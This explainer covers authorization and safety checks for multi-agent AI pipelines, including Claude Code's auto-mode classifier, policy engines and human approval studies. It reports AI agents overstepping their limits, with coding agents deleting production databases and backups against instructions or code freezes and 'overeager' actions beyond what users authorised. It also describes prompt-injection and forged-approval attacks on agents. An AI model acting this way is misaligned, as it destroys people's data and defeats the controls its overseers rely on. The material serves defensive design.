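The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers messages between agents, including agents from different companies. According to Tyk's *A2A protocol*, it reached version 1.0 in 2026 and the Linux Foundation governs it. AI Era's *A2A Protocol* reports that the receiving server must authenticate every request and is responsible for deciding what the caller may do. The A2A Protocol specification does not define how a caller gets its credentials.

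An A2A agent publishes an Agent Card, sometimes signed, that lists its skills and login requirements. Identra's *What is the A2A protocol?*, a vendor's guide, warns against assuming that A2A passes along a user's permissions. If Halden Paper's agent sends a new account number, authentication can show that the message came from that agent, but not that anyone at Halden Paper authorized to change the account approved it.

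NIST has not yet issued a guideline for agents that would fill these gaps. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on the subject. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE), summarizes the comments, but the project's scope is still undecided. For now, NIST advises companies to build on existing standards such as OAuth.

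### What existing frameworks leave out

Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker controls everything a model writes, then ask what would still limit the damage. They list eight requirements and check whether MCP and three frameworks for building teams of agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) meet them.

| Requirement | The three frameworks | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Trace every delegation to a person | No | Partly |
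| Only narrow permissions when delegating | No | No |
| Tie each token to its holder | No | Partly |
| Issue short-lived tokens | No | Yes |
| Replace keys automatically | No | Unclear |
| Revoke permissions promptly | No | Unclear |
| Keep a log that reveals tampering | No | Unclear |
| Check permissions outside the model | No | Partly |

"Unclear" marks three requirements on which the paper's own tables disagree, with one table giving partial credit and another none.

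The frameworks don't claim to be authorization systems, and a developer can add these controls. The table describes what happens without them. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, but they only inspected the code of the other two and read MCP's specification.

They also found that no existing standard meets all eight requirements. Token exchange records the delegation chain, macaroons narrow the permissions passed along it, and other standards tie tokens to their holders, but no standard describes how to combine these methods for agents that delegate to other agents.

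Their own solution is a broker, a program that sits between the agents and their tools. At each handoff, it issues a short-lived token that is tied to the receiving agent and grants narrower permissions than the last. It checks every tool call against the token. The broker withstood 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged or altered tokens. A stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity, so the broker depends on the system that verifies each agent's identity. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

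Dantuluri and Sundi haven't connected the broker to the frameworks, tested it with a live model or released its code. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product for the same purpose.

### Bounded Agents: permitted actions that combine into a forbidden one

Even a correctly narrowed scope can allow two actions that are dangerous only in combination, such as reading private files and sending email. Muruaga, an independent researcher, addresses this with a gateway that keeps a history of each session and checks every request against it.

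A scope in this system has four parts: permitted resources $R$, permitted types of action $A$, permitted classes of data $D$, and forbidden combinations of actions $X$. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the parent's scope with the scope of the child's role:

$$R_{\text{child}} = R_{\text{parent}} \cap R_{\text{role}}, \qquad X_{\text{child}} = X_{\text{parent}} \cup X_{\text{role}}$$

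$A$ and $D$ follow the same rule as $R$, so permissions can only shrink and prohibitions can only accumulate. The gateway then applies six checks to each request, and refuses it if any of them fails:

1. Identity: the agent is a verified member of the session's chain of delegation.
2. Scope: the action is within the agent's narrowed scope, stays within the session's budget and doesn't complete a forbidden combination.
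3. Context: the request belongs to this task and this version of the policy, so nobody can replay an old one.
4. Approval: a high-impact action has a single-use approval for that exact action.
5. Evidence: the log is available to record the action.
6. Intent: the action fits the task that the user declared at the start.

The budget limits how much damage a session can do. Muruaga scores each resource from 0 to 1 for the harm its misuse could cause, and by default gives a sub-agent 70% of its parent's ceiling. A Writer directly below an orchestrator with a ceiling of 1 would have a ceiling of 0.7. The example score for a production database is 0.88, so the Writer could not touch the payments database unless the company changed the default.

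#### Writing the forbidden combinations

Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome if every such outcome requires at least one pair of actions on the list. The gateway must check requests one at a time. Otherwise, two agents could each request half of a forbidden pair at the same moment, and both requests would pass.

The list of forbidden pairs is hard to get right. If the company forbade web requests and database reads in the same session, the Collector's first web request would stop the Writer from reading the payments database. The rule applies in either order, but only a web request made after a read can leak what the Writer read. The system also supports ordered sequences of actions, which would suit the register better. Muruaga uses them to catch an agent that reads a file, copies its contents elsewhere and then sends the copy.

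An incomplete list can fail badly. In one test, removing a single pair raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%.

#### What the checks blocked

The evaluation had 3,154 instances, some of which reused the same AgentDojo tasks. For AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would have followed the attacker's instructions. The tests from InjecAgent and ASB, two other collections of attacks on agents, ran without a live model, and every attack counted as a success unless the gateway blocked it. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

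| Benchmark | Attack | Without the gateway | With the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Sending data or money out | 75–100 | 0 |
| AgentDojo | Destroying data | 38.6 | 4.0 |
| AgentDojo | Manipulating records | 90.5 | 12.1 |
| InjecAgent | Stealing data | 100 | 0 |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm | 100 | 60.4 |
| ASB | Disruptive attacks | 100 | 0 |
| ASB | Stealthy attacks | 100 | 30 |

The gateway did best against attacks that need two or more steps, such as reading data and then sending it. Most of the direct-harm attacks in InjecAgent took only one action, which was within the agent's scope.

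In AgentDojo, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded. Four deleted files because the list lacked the right pair. The other 14 used the same type of action as the user's own task, and two of those changed a scheduled bank payment. A forged invoice that changes Halden Paper's account would belong with these 14, because the finance manager asked for an update to that record.

The checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds for 99% of requests on an idle laptop, not counting the model or the network. They had a much larger effect on task completion. Across 949 combinations of a task and an attack, completion fell by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a person's approval of high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused them. In banking, it fell from 68.8% to 58.8% with simulated approval and to 50.0% with refusal.

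Muruaga also compared the gateway with Progent, an earlier system that applies written rules to each tool call. Neither system let an attack through in that comparison, and Progent completed slightly more tasks. The results therefore support strict checks outside the model more than the gateway's specific design.

Muruaga wrote 24 attack variants meant to defeat the system, and the gateway blocked 23. The other one succeeded because it was split across two sessions, and the history restarts with each session. The same method could work against the register. The company could forbid an agent from changing an account there and paying it in the same session, but an attacker who changed Halden Paper's account today would only have to wait for next week's payment run.

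### Misuse within scope

Correct delegation limits the damage an agent can do, but it can't stop the agent from misusing a permission that its task requires. In OMNI-LEAK, the SQL agent was working for a privileged user who was allowed to see the stolen numbers.

Kolhe describes a similar case from the security research group Unit 42. A financial assistant asked a research agent for market news. The reply contained a hidden instruction, and the assistant bought ten shares without its user seeing the order. Kolhe blames the research agent's inherited access to the stock-buying tool. But in Kolhe's account, the assistant placed the order itself, so narrowing the research agent's token wouldn't have prevented the purchase.

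Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocks confused deputies, but it can do so only when the action falls outside the delegated task. Suppose the Writer's token lets it change only the account number of supplier 3107, for the next five minutes, on behalf of the finance manager. A forged invoice can no longer affect the other 9,999 suppliers in a register of 10,000, but it can still lead the Writer to change supplier 3107's account number from 48772086 to 29694417, even though every field of the token is correct.

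## Checks when work is delegated and when results return

A correct token shows that the Writer may change supplier 3107's account, but not that the finance manager wanted the new number to be 29694417. To check that, software has to compare the agents' actions with her request. It can do this when an orchestrator gives part of a job to another agent, called a sub-agent, and again when the sub-agent returns its result.

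When a task is delegated, the sub-agent hasn't read or done anything yet, so the first check can only cover whether the user wanted the task. This check has to happen before the sub-agent receives the task, because the task will arrive as a user's request and look authorised. The sub-agent may then read untrusted pages while it works, and an instruction planted in one of them may divert it from even an acceptable task. The second check, made when the result returns, therefore has to cover what the sub-agent did while working.

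Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes both checks in a coding tool rather than a data pipeline. Claude Code's agent edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and it can start sub-agents and read their reports. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The classifier guards against harms such as deleted files and leaked passwords, not false account numbers, so the register can use the same design but can't assume the same error rates.

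### How auto mode works

Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands or changes files. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic says that people stop paying close attention over time. Auto mode replaces most of the requests with four checks:

| Check | What it examines | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Screen on what the agent reads | Tool results, such as files and web pages | Add a warning before the agent reads them |
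| Classifier on what the agent does | Each proposed action that no rule exempts | Block the action |
| Delegation check | The task for a sub-agent | Refuse to start the sub-agent |
| Return check | The sub-agent's actions and final report | Add a warning to the report |

Written rules allow some actions without running the classifier, including reading files and editing files in the project's folder. For other actions, the classifier first gives a yes or no without reasoning, and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it runs again and reasons in writing, which removes most false alarms. A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

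The classifier applies the same rules to every action a sub-agent takes. In the original design, the return check reviewed only those actions. It now also reads the sub-agent's final report, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*. Users can't exempt delegation from review, because auto mode sets aside any rule that would let the agent start sub-agents freely.

### What the classifier doesn't read

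The action classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose because an agent that is about to do something wrong can also write a persuasive excuse, such as that the user approved the step earlier. It removes tool results because an attacker's text enters through them. If a file contains instructions to send passwords to a web address, the classifier can block the agent from sending them without reading the file, since the user never asked for it.

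Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. When it could read the prose and the tool results, it got worse at recognising actions that went too far. When it could read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

Because the classifier doesn't see tool results, it can't tell where a value came from. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a search or invented it. This is a serious problem for the register, because a call that stores 29694417 looks the same whether the number came from a phone confirmation or a fake web page. A label could tell the classifier where the number came from without exposing it to the page. In Claude Code, a company's own software can attach such a label as a note to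 a tool result, and the classifier reads the note but not the result.

### The published error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on real tool calls by its employees, real "overeager" actions, and synthetic attempts to leak data. In an overeager action, an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user authorised.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
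| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic leaks missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 20, but it approves some dangerous actions that the first stage flagged. The 17% corresponds to about nine misses. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. In one case, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In others, it treated one earlier approval as covering a similar action later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

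This weakness matters most at delegation, where the check is only about consent. But Anthropic's post gives no separate error rates for the delegation and return checks.

### The figures behind the new default

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares how often people and auto mode's classifier stop dangerous commands. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers also refused less often as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

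Only six testers refused a command that auto mode had allowed. Requiring both approvals would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the testers worked in an artificial environment, with no projects of their own at stake. An employee responsible for a company's payments might review commands more carefully.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Auto mode was still optional at the time, so its users may have been doing different work.

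Two outside companies tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the classifier. The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

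Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence of the classifier's effect, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. The tests are more informative about Auto-review, a rival design in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version.

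Willison (2026) responded that he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result. Later that month, he reported that security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode, which Rehberger says works 80% of the time.

### What independent tests found

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 system-management requests that made the user's aim clear but deliberately left vague which resources the agent could touch and how much risk was acceptable. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. More than a third of all the changes never reached the classifier, because the agent made them by editing project files, which auto mode exempts. Among the 160 actions that reached it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute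 the gap between their results and the 17% to the different workload.

If the payments database also imported accounts from a spreadsheet, that spreadsheet would be the register's counterpart to the exempt files. A check on the Writer's database tool would miss any change an agent made by editing the spreadsheet.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses harm that doesn't appear in the text of a command. The same build command may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. Wu and colleagues built Caper, which runs each command in an isolated container and reports the changes to a model that decides whether to approve them. If the model refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. The paper compares Caper with auto mode and with YoloFS, which shows the agent what it changed after each command and leaves the agent to undo any damage. The table gives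 percentages.

| System | Harm in general coding tasks | Harm from tools with hidden effects | Harmless versions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7 | 71.6 | Not applicable |
| Auto mode | 14.8 | 62.7 | 3.9 |
| YoloFS | 21.2 | 35.3 | Not applicable |
| Caper | 6.7 | 7.8 | 1.0 |

Neither the agent nor the classifier used Anthropic's models, so these figures reflect auto mode's design more than the product customers use. When Caper replaced the classifier in Claude Code, with the same models, harm caused by hidden effects fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of the comparison because its automatic reviewer, by default, examines only requests to act outside the project's workspace, and most of the harm in their tests happened inside the workspace.

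These studies tested individual actions. They don't show how well a delegation check or a return check works.

### A task and a result that should fail

Suppose the finance manager asks an orchestrator to refresh Halden Paper's record. The Collector reads a web page with planted text about a new "verification portal" for suppliers and repeats the text in its reply. The orchestrator then assigns the Writer to list all suppliers' bank details so that the Collector can upload them. The Writer's role includes reading the payments database, so a check of its role alone would allow this task. The delegation check compares the task with the manager's message. She asked for an update to one supplier's record and never mentioned an upload, so the check should block the task before the Writer starts.

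Suppose the orchestrator instead writes a task to set supplier 3107's account to 29694417. This looks much more like the manager's request, and a classifier could easily mistake that request for consent to any new number. Anthropic has a stricter rule for actions the classifier has already blocked. To clear the block, the user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers one action. If the register applied this rule to every account change, the manager would have to state the new number herself. She could do so safely only after confirming it with Halden Paper.

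A returned result can fail its check even when the task was acceptable. Suppose the orchestrator asks the Collector to find Halden Paper's current account. The Collector's action log shows that it opened the invoice and then visited three web addresses unrelated to the supplier. In its report, the Collector gives the account number, says the registry check is complete, and tells the Writer to skip further review. The Collector has no tool for searching the registry, so it can't have completed that check. The return check should flag both the unexplained visits and the instruction to the Writer.

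### Warning, discarding or holding

Auto mode would still deliver that report to the orchestrator, with a security warning at the top. This preserves useful work if the alarm is false, which matters when a sub-agent has spent hours on a task. But the orchestrator also reads the planted text, and the warning is only more text in the same context window. Anthropic is stricter about actions than reports. Claude Code blocks an action if the classifier gives no verdict, but if the classifier is unavailable for a return check, the report is delivered with a note to verify the work.

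The YoloFS results give some idea of what can go wrong when an agent must respond to information it receives after it has acted. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and only three of those ended in harm. Of the 36 runs where it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. YoloFS gives the agent a summary of changes but no warning, so auto mode's return check might do better, though neither can take back a password the agent has already sent.

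Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 10,000 results for the register come from a hijacked Collector, and the return check flags 16 of them and about 40 (0.4%) of the good ones. If the company discards everything flagged, four bad results get through and it has to redo 40 good ones. If it only adds warnings, and the next agent ignores them about as often as the agent in YoloFS failed to undo its changes, five or six of the flagged bad results also get through. Discarding is the better choice here because redoing 40 invoices costs less than sending several payments to a fraudster.

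The company can also hold a flagged result. Ordinary code puts it in a queue for an employee to review and passes nothing to the next agent, so a false alarm delays the work without discarding it. Results without a verdict should go into the same queue.

### The price of a check at every hop

Each check sends part of the session to a model and waits for an answer. The approving model in Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds per command. Suppose one supplier record involves three agents, and each needs a delegation check, a return check and five checks on its actions. At that speed, the 21 checks would take about 67 seconds if they ran one after another. If each check independently had a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one per record would be

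$$1 - 0.996^{21} \approx 8\%$$

The register doesn't need all of these checks. In the fixed chain, the developer wrote each agent's task in advance, so there is no new task to compare with the user's request. A delegation check is worth adding where a model writes the task.

Without these checks, programmers often face constant permission requests. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's own site, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a blocked action. One Gusto engineer still checks each step when he works on live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic also recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and a change to a supplier's bank account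 deserves the same care.

Letting a model give approval can also conflict with a company's own rules. InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode* quotes Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at the games company Playtika, as saying that most governance documents still name a human as the approver.

### What a return check can't see

If the Collector opens the fake Halden Paper page and reports 29694417, it takes the same steps as it would with the genuine page, so a return check for signs that the agent was hijacked has nothing to flag.

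The return check also has little to examine when an agent mostly reads. Claude Code's requests to the classifier omit file reads, searches and tool results, so for a Collector that reads stored invoices, little would remain except the final report. The agent writes that report itself, and Anthropic had withheld agents' prose from the classifier that checks actions because it can mislead. A hijacked Collector could use the report to persuade both the return check and the orchestrator.

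Both checks depend on the user's messages still being available. If the finance manager writes "don't change any account until I've phoned the supplier", the classifier should block the change. But it rereads the conversation at every check, so it may miss that instruction if Claude Code condenses older messages in a long session. Anthropic therefore advises users who need a guarantee to add a deny rule, which blocks the action whatever the conversation contains.

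## Checks before data is written

A deny rule is most useful at the last step before the database changes, because every wrong value has to go through that step. A false account number might reach the Writer through the Checker, through an orchestrator that skipped the Checker, or from a record that an agent stored months ago. A check at one handoff covers only the values passed there, but the payments database can be set up so that all writes go through a single point.

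A write check tests whether a proposed change is permitted and its content is valid before the change reaches stored data. If a false account number gets past the check, a company can still roll back the record, but a payment may already have gone out.

### One entrance to the database

The write check covers every change only if there is no other way in. The company could arrange this as follows:

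1. One ordinary program, the write service, has the only database login that can change supplier records.
2. The Writer has no database password. It sends the write service a proposed change.
3. The write service runs its checks, then makes the change, refuses it or holds it for an employee.
4. Scripts, spreadsheet imports and employees' own tools go through the same service.

The fourth step closes the spreadsheet route described earlier, but it is easy to forget. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Bauplan, a platform for analytical data, where data-processing code runs without network access and a single interface starts every job.

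### When agents deleted live databases

Agents that reached live data without such a check have caused several accidents. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that a coding agent from Replit had wiped a database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing it, said that a freeze on all changes was in force at the time, but it evidently didn't stop the agent's commands.

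In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, lost the live database that its customers depended on. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups with one call to the cloud provider Railway. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident monitor.

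PocketOS had three protections that should have helped:

- Written instructions told the agent not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, as Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports. The agent ignored them.
- The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing. According to Techzine, it ran into a problem with its credentials and used a token that was meant for a limited function but gave broad permissions at Railway.
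- The company had backups, but the same call deleted them.

OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes a similar case, in which Claude Code deleted the production database and backups of DataTalks.Club while moving the site to a new server. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (July 2026) reports another, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and backups restored only part of the data.

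All of these accidents happened without an attacker. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security vendor Cyera, counts 188 such cases, but the failure rate is unknown without the number of agents in use. The agents in the cases above were also coding agents that could run general commands. A Writer that can only propose a change to one field could not have deleted a database. But a wrong change to an account number may go unnoticed until a supplier complains, while people quickly notice a missing database.

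### A policy engine that refuses by default

In the write service, a policy engine decides whether the proposed action is allowed. It should deny by default, blocking every action unless a written rule permits it. If a developer forgets a rule, the engine blocks legitimate work and somebody complains. If the engine instead allowed everything except a list of forbidden actions, a forgotten rule would let an attack through, and perhaps nobody would notice.

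The engine receives only the proposed action and its scope, including which agent is acting and for whom. It doesn't receive the invoice, the Checker's approval or the Writer's reasons, so it has no text that could persuade it. For the register, it would decide like this:

| Proposed action | Matching rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Writer changes supplier 3107's account for the finance manager | The Writer may propose account changes for users who have that right | Go on to the value checks |
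| Writer changes supplier 3107's account for a buyer | None | Refuse |
| Collector changes supplier 3107's account | None | Refuse |
| Writer deletes supplier 3107 | None | Refuse |

Companies can buy or download such engines. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes one that checks every tool call against rules written in the Cedar language. The check happens at a gateway outside the agent's reasoning, and a separate step pauses high-risk changes until a person approves them.

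### What happens when the Validator is compromised

Safin and colleagues tested how much a policy engine helps when the agent that reviews the work can no longer be trusted. In their pipeline, a Supervisor passes each task to a Researcher, which gathers information, then to a Validator, which approves or rejects the action, and then to an Executor, which carries it out. The database held the headers of 1,000 emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran each one three times with different random seeds. Every agent that used a model used the same version of Gemma 4.

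Before the Executor acts, an authorization layer makes two checks. One is for a signed approval token, which shows that whoever approved the action had a secret key. In simplified form, the token is

$$t = \text{HMAC}(K,\ \text{task},\ \text{scope},\ \text{nonce})$$

Here $K$ is the key and HMAC is the same function that macaroons use. The nonce is a number that the system accepts only once, so nobody can reuse an old approval. Changing the task or the scope would also make the token invalid. The other check is a policy engine, which the paper calls a policy oracle. It applies its own rules to determine whether the action is allowed, regardless of the Validator's approval.

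One attack replaced the Validator with a routine that had the signing key and approved every task without calling the model. In another attack, the Validator worked normally, but the Researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval. The table shows the average results in percent.

| Attack | Authorization layer | Unsafe tasks carried out | Judgment Bypass Rate | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
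| Compromised Validator | Off | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Compromised Validator | On | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Forged approval in a document | Off | 0 | 0 | 59.3 |
| Forged approval in a document | On | 0 | 0 | 49.1 |

When the Validator was compromised, all 72 unsafe trials ended in a real change with the layer off, and none did with it on.

The Judgment Bypass Rate measures whether an attack defeated the reviewer, even if the action was later stopped:

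$$\text{JBR} = \frac{\text{attacked unsafe trials in which the Validator's review was bypassed}}{\text{all attacked unsafe trials}}$$

The 100% in the second row shows that the policy engine alone was preventing unsafe actions, so a single mistake in the rules could let an attack through. A company that counted only unsafe actions would see the 0% beside it and might conclude that its Validator was working. The 100% does not measure the model, because the researchers had removed the model from the review.

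#### The policy did the work

Safin and colleagues then switched on one check at a time. The token check alone gave the same results as no protection, because an attacker who holds the key can sign any approval. The policy engine alone gave the same results as both checks together. They ran the 60 tasks only once in each setting.

Despite this result, signed tokens can still be useful against an attacker without the key, who couldn't forge an approval or reuse an old one. The experiment didn't test such an attacker. In the register, the key should stay in the write service, where no agent can read it.

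The 0% result also depends on the rules being right. The main policy copied the labels that marked each task as safe or unsafe, so it was almost certain to match them. The researchers repeated the attacks with a handwritten policy, a short list of actions and the resources each action may access. It gave the correct answer on all 60 tasks, and no unsafe action was allowed. But the same team wrote the tasks and both policies. A company that writes rules for requests it hasn't seen will probably make mistakes.

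#### A suspicious Validator blocks honest work

The forged approval never made the Validator accept an unsafe task, but it did make it reject 49.1% of the safe ones. The rate was 59.3% with the authorization layer off, but the layer can't explain the difference because it acts only after the Validator has approved a task. The Validator's behaviour varied a lot between runs, and the 95% confidence interval around 49.1% is 28% to 70%. If the register's Checker reacted in the same way, someone could disrupt payments just by sending invoices that contain crude claims of approval.

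A filter called the Observer reduced these false alarms. It is an extra call to the same model, placed between the Researcher and the Validator, that removes claims that someone has already reviewed or approved the task and leaves the rest of the message unchanged. With the Observer in place, the Validator blocked safe tasks in 8 of 108 trials (7.4%), down from 53 (49.1%).

Without the suspicious claim, the Validator judged the tasks themselves and wrongly approved 3 of the 72 unsafe trials. The policy engine blocked all three. The Observer can't approve or block anything, so the database's safety doesn't depend on it.

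Safin and colleagues point out that their injections were conspicuous, because each contained explicit claims of an approval, a confidence score and a trusted origin. A subtler text might get past both the Observer and the Validator, but it would not affect the policy engine, which never reads the document. The results also come from only one model and one design.

### Checking the value as well as the permission

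An agent with permission to change Halden Paper's account number could enter a fraudster's number instead of the real one, so the write service needs to check the number as well as the permission.

#### Format and consistency

Besides the division by 97 described earlier, two other tests are just as easy to run. The write service can require each proposal to include the account number it would replace. If the proposal gives 48772086 and the register now has a different number, the Writer was working from an old copy, and the service should refuse the change. The service can also hold any proposal whose new account number already belongs to another supplier. That would catch a Collector that had copied the details of a firm with a similar name, as well as a fraudster who used one account to impersonate several suppliers.

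#### A second source that the attacker can't prepare

A phone call to the supplier is the strongest test of a new account, but only if the company calls the right number. A fraudster could send a harmless-looking notice that Halden Paper has a new phone number, wait a week, and then send the forged invoice. The employee would call the number on file and reach the fraudster.

The write service can prevent this by rejecting a recently changed phone number as confirmation. It has to store the date of each change in the database so that the rule still applies in later sessions.

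#### Limits on the number of changes

AWS warns that an agent can carry out an unintended action at machine speed, before anyone can intervene. A daily limit restricts the damage.

Suppose that 200 of the register's 10,000 suppliers change banks in a year of 250 working days, or 0.8 a day on average. If the changes are independent, the chance of more than five on one day is

$$1 - e^{-0.8}\sum_{k=0}^{5}\frac{0.8^k}{k!} \approx 0.018\%$$

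A limit of five would interrupt legitimate work about once in 20 years, but would stop a faulty Writer from changing thousands of accounts in an afternoon. The changes won't always be independent, since a bank merger could give dozens of suppliers new accounts at once. An employee would then have to raise the limit for a day. A fraudster who sends one invoice a month would never reach the limit.

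#### Staging and delay

The pipeline can write its proposed changes to a staging table, which the payment system doesn't read. Software copies them to the live table once they pass the checks.

Bauplan applies this idea to whole datasets. In *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (2025), each run works on a branch that starts with the same data as production and keeps new writes separate. The system merges the results into production in one operation, and only if the run succeeds, so a run that fails halfway doesn't change production. In *GitLake* (2026), agents propose changes on branches, and people review what should reach production.

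A successful run only shows that the program finished, so a branch full of false account numbers could merge without an error. Staging helps protect the register mainly by letting an employee see a whole day's proposed changes together. If three unrelated suppliers all moved to the same small bank, that would look odd in a list but might not in three separate requests.

Delaying payments to a new account gives the supplier time to object. Suppose the write service emails Halden Paper's existing contact about the new account and holds payments for three working days. In the earlier example, the company complained two weeks after its money had gone elsewhere. With this notice, it could have complained before the payment went out. However, some suppliers who really have changed banks will receive their money late.

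### How carefully people approve changes

The riskiest fields also need a person's approval, but people often approve things they should refuse, as most of the testers in Anthropic's study did. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Of those, 80 involved users who had set the agent to proceed without asking, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effects.

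A permission check depends heavily on what the prompt shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the register. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then ask for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

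The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
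| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving volunteers more information. The combined statement, which might say that the attachment contained raw invoice rows, may have helped further. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It didn't help with violations that depended on several earlier steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 with either display. Unsafe requests are far rarer at a real company than in the study, which may make reviewers there less alert.

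Even the best prompt in the study let through almost a quarter of unsafe requests. If two reviewers made mistakes at that rate independently, they would both approve about 6% of unsafe requests, but reviewers who read the same misleading statement may well make the same mistake.

Asking people for approval less often may not be enough to prevent overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw fewer prompts but blocked only about 40%.

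They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were shown. Some of these actions were harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, so approval wasn't always a mistake. Yan also assigned some later participants directly to the group with standing rules, so the comparison isn't fully random. Still, the register shouldn't leave a decision to an employee if the company can make it in advance with a rule.

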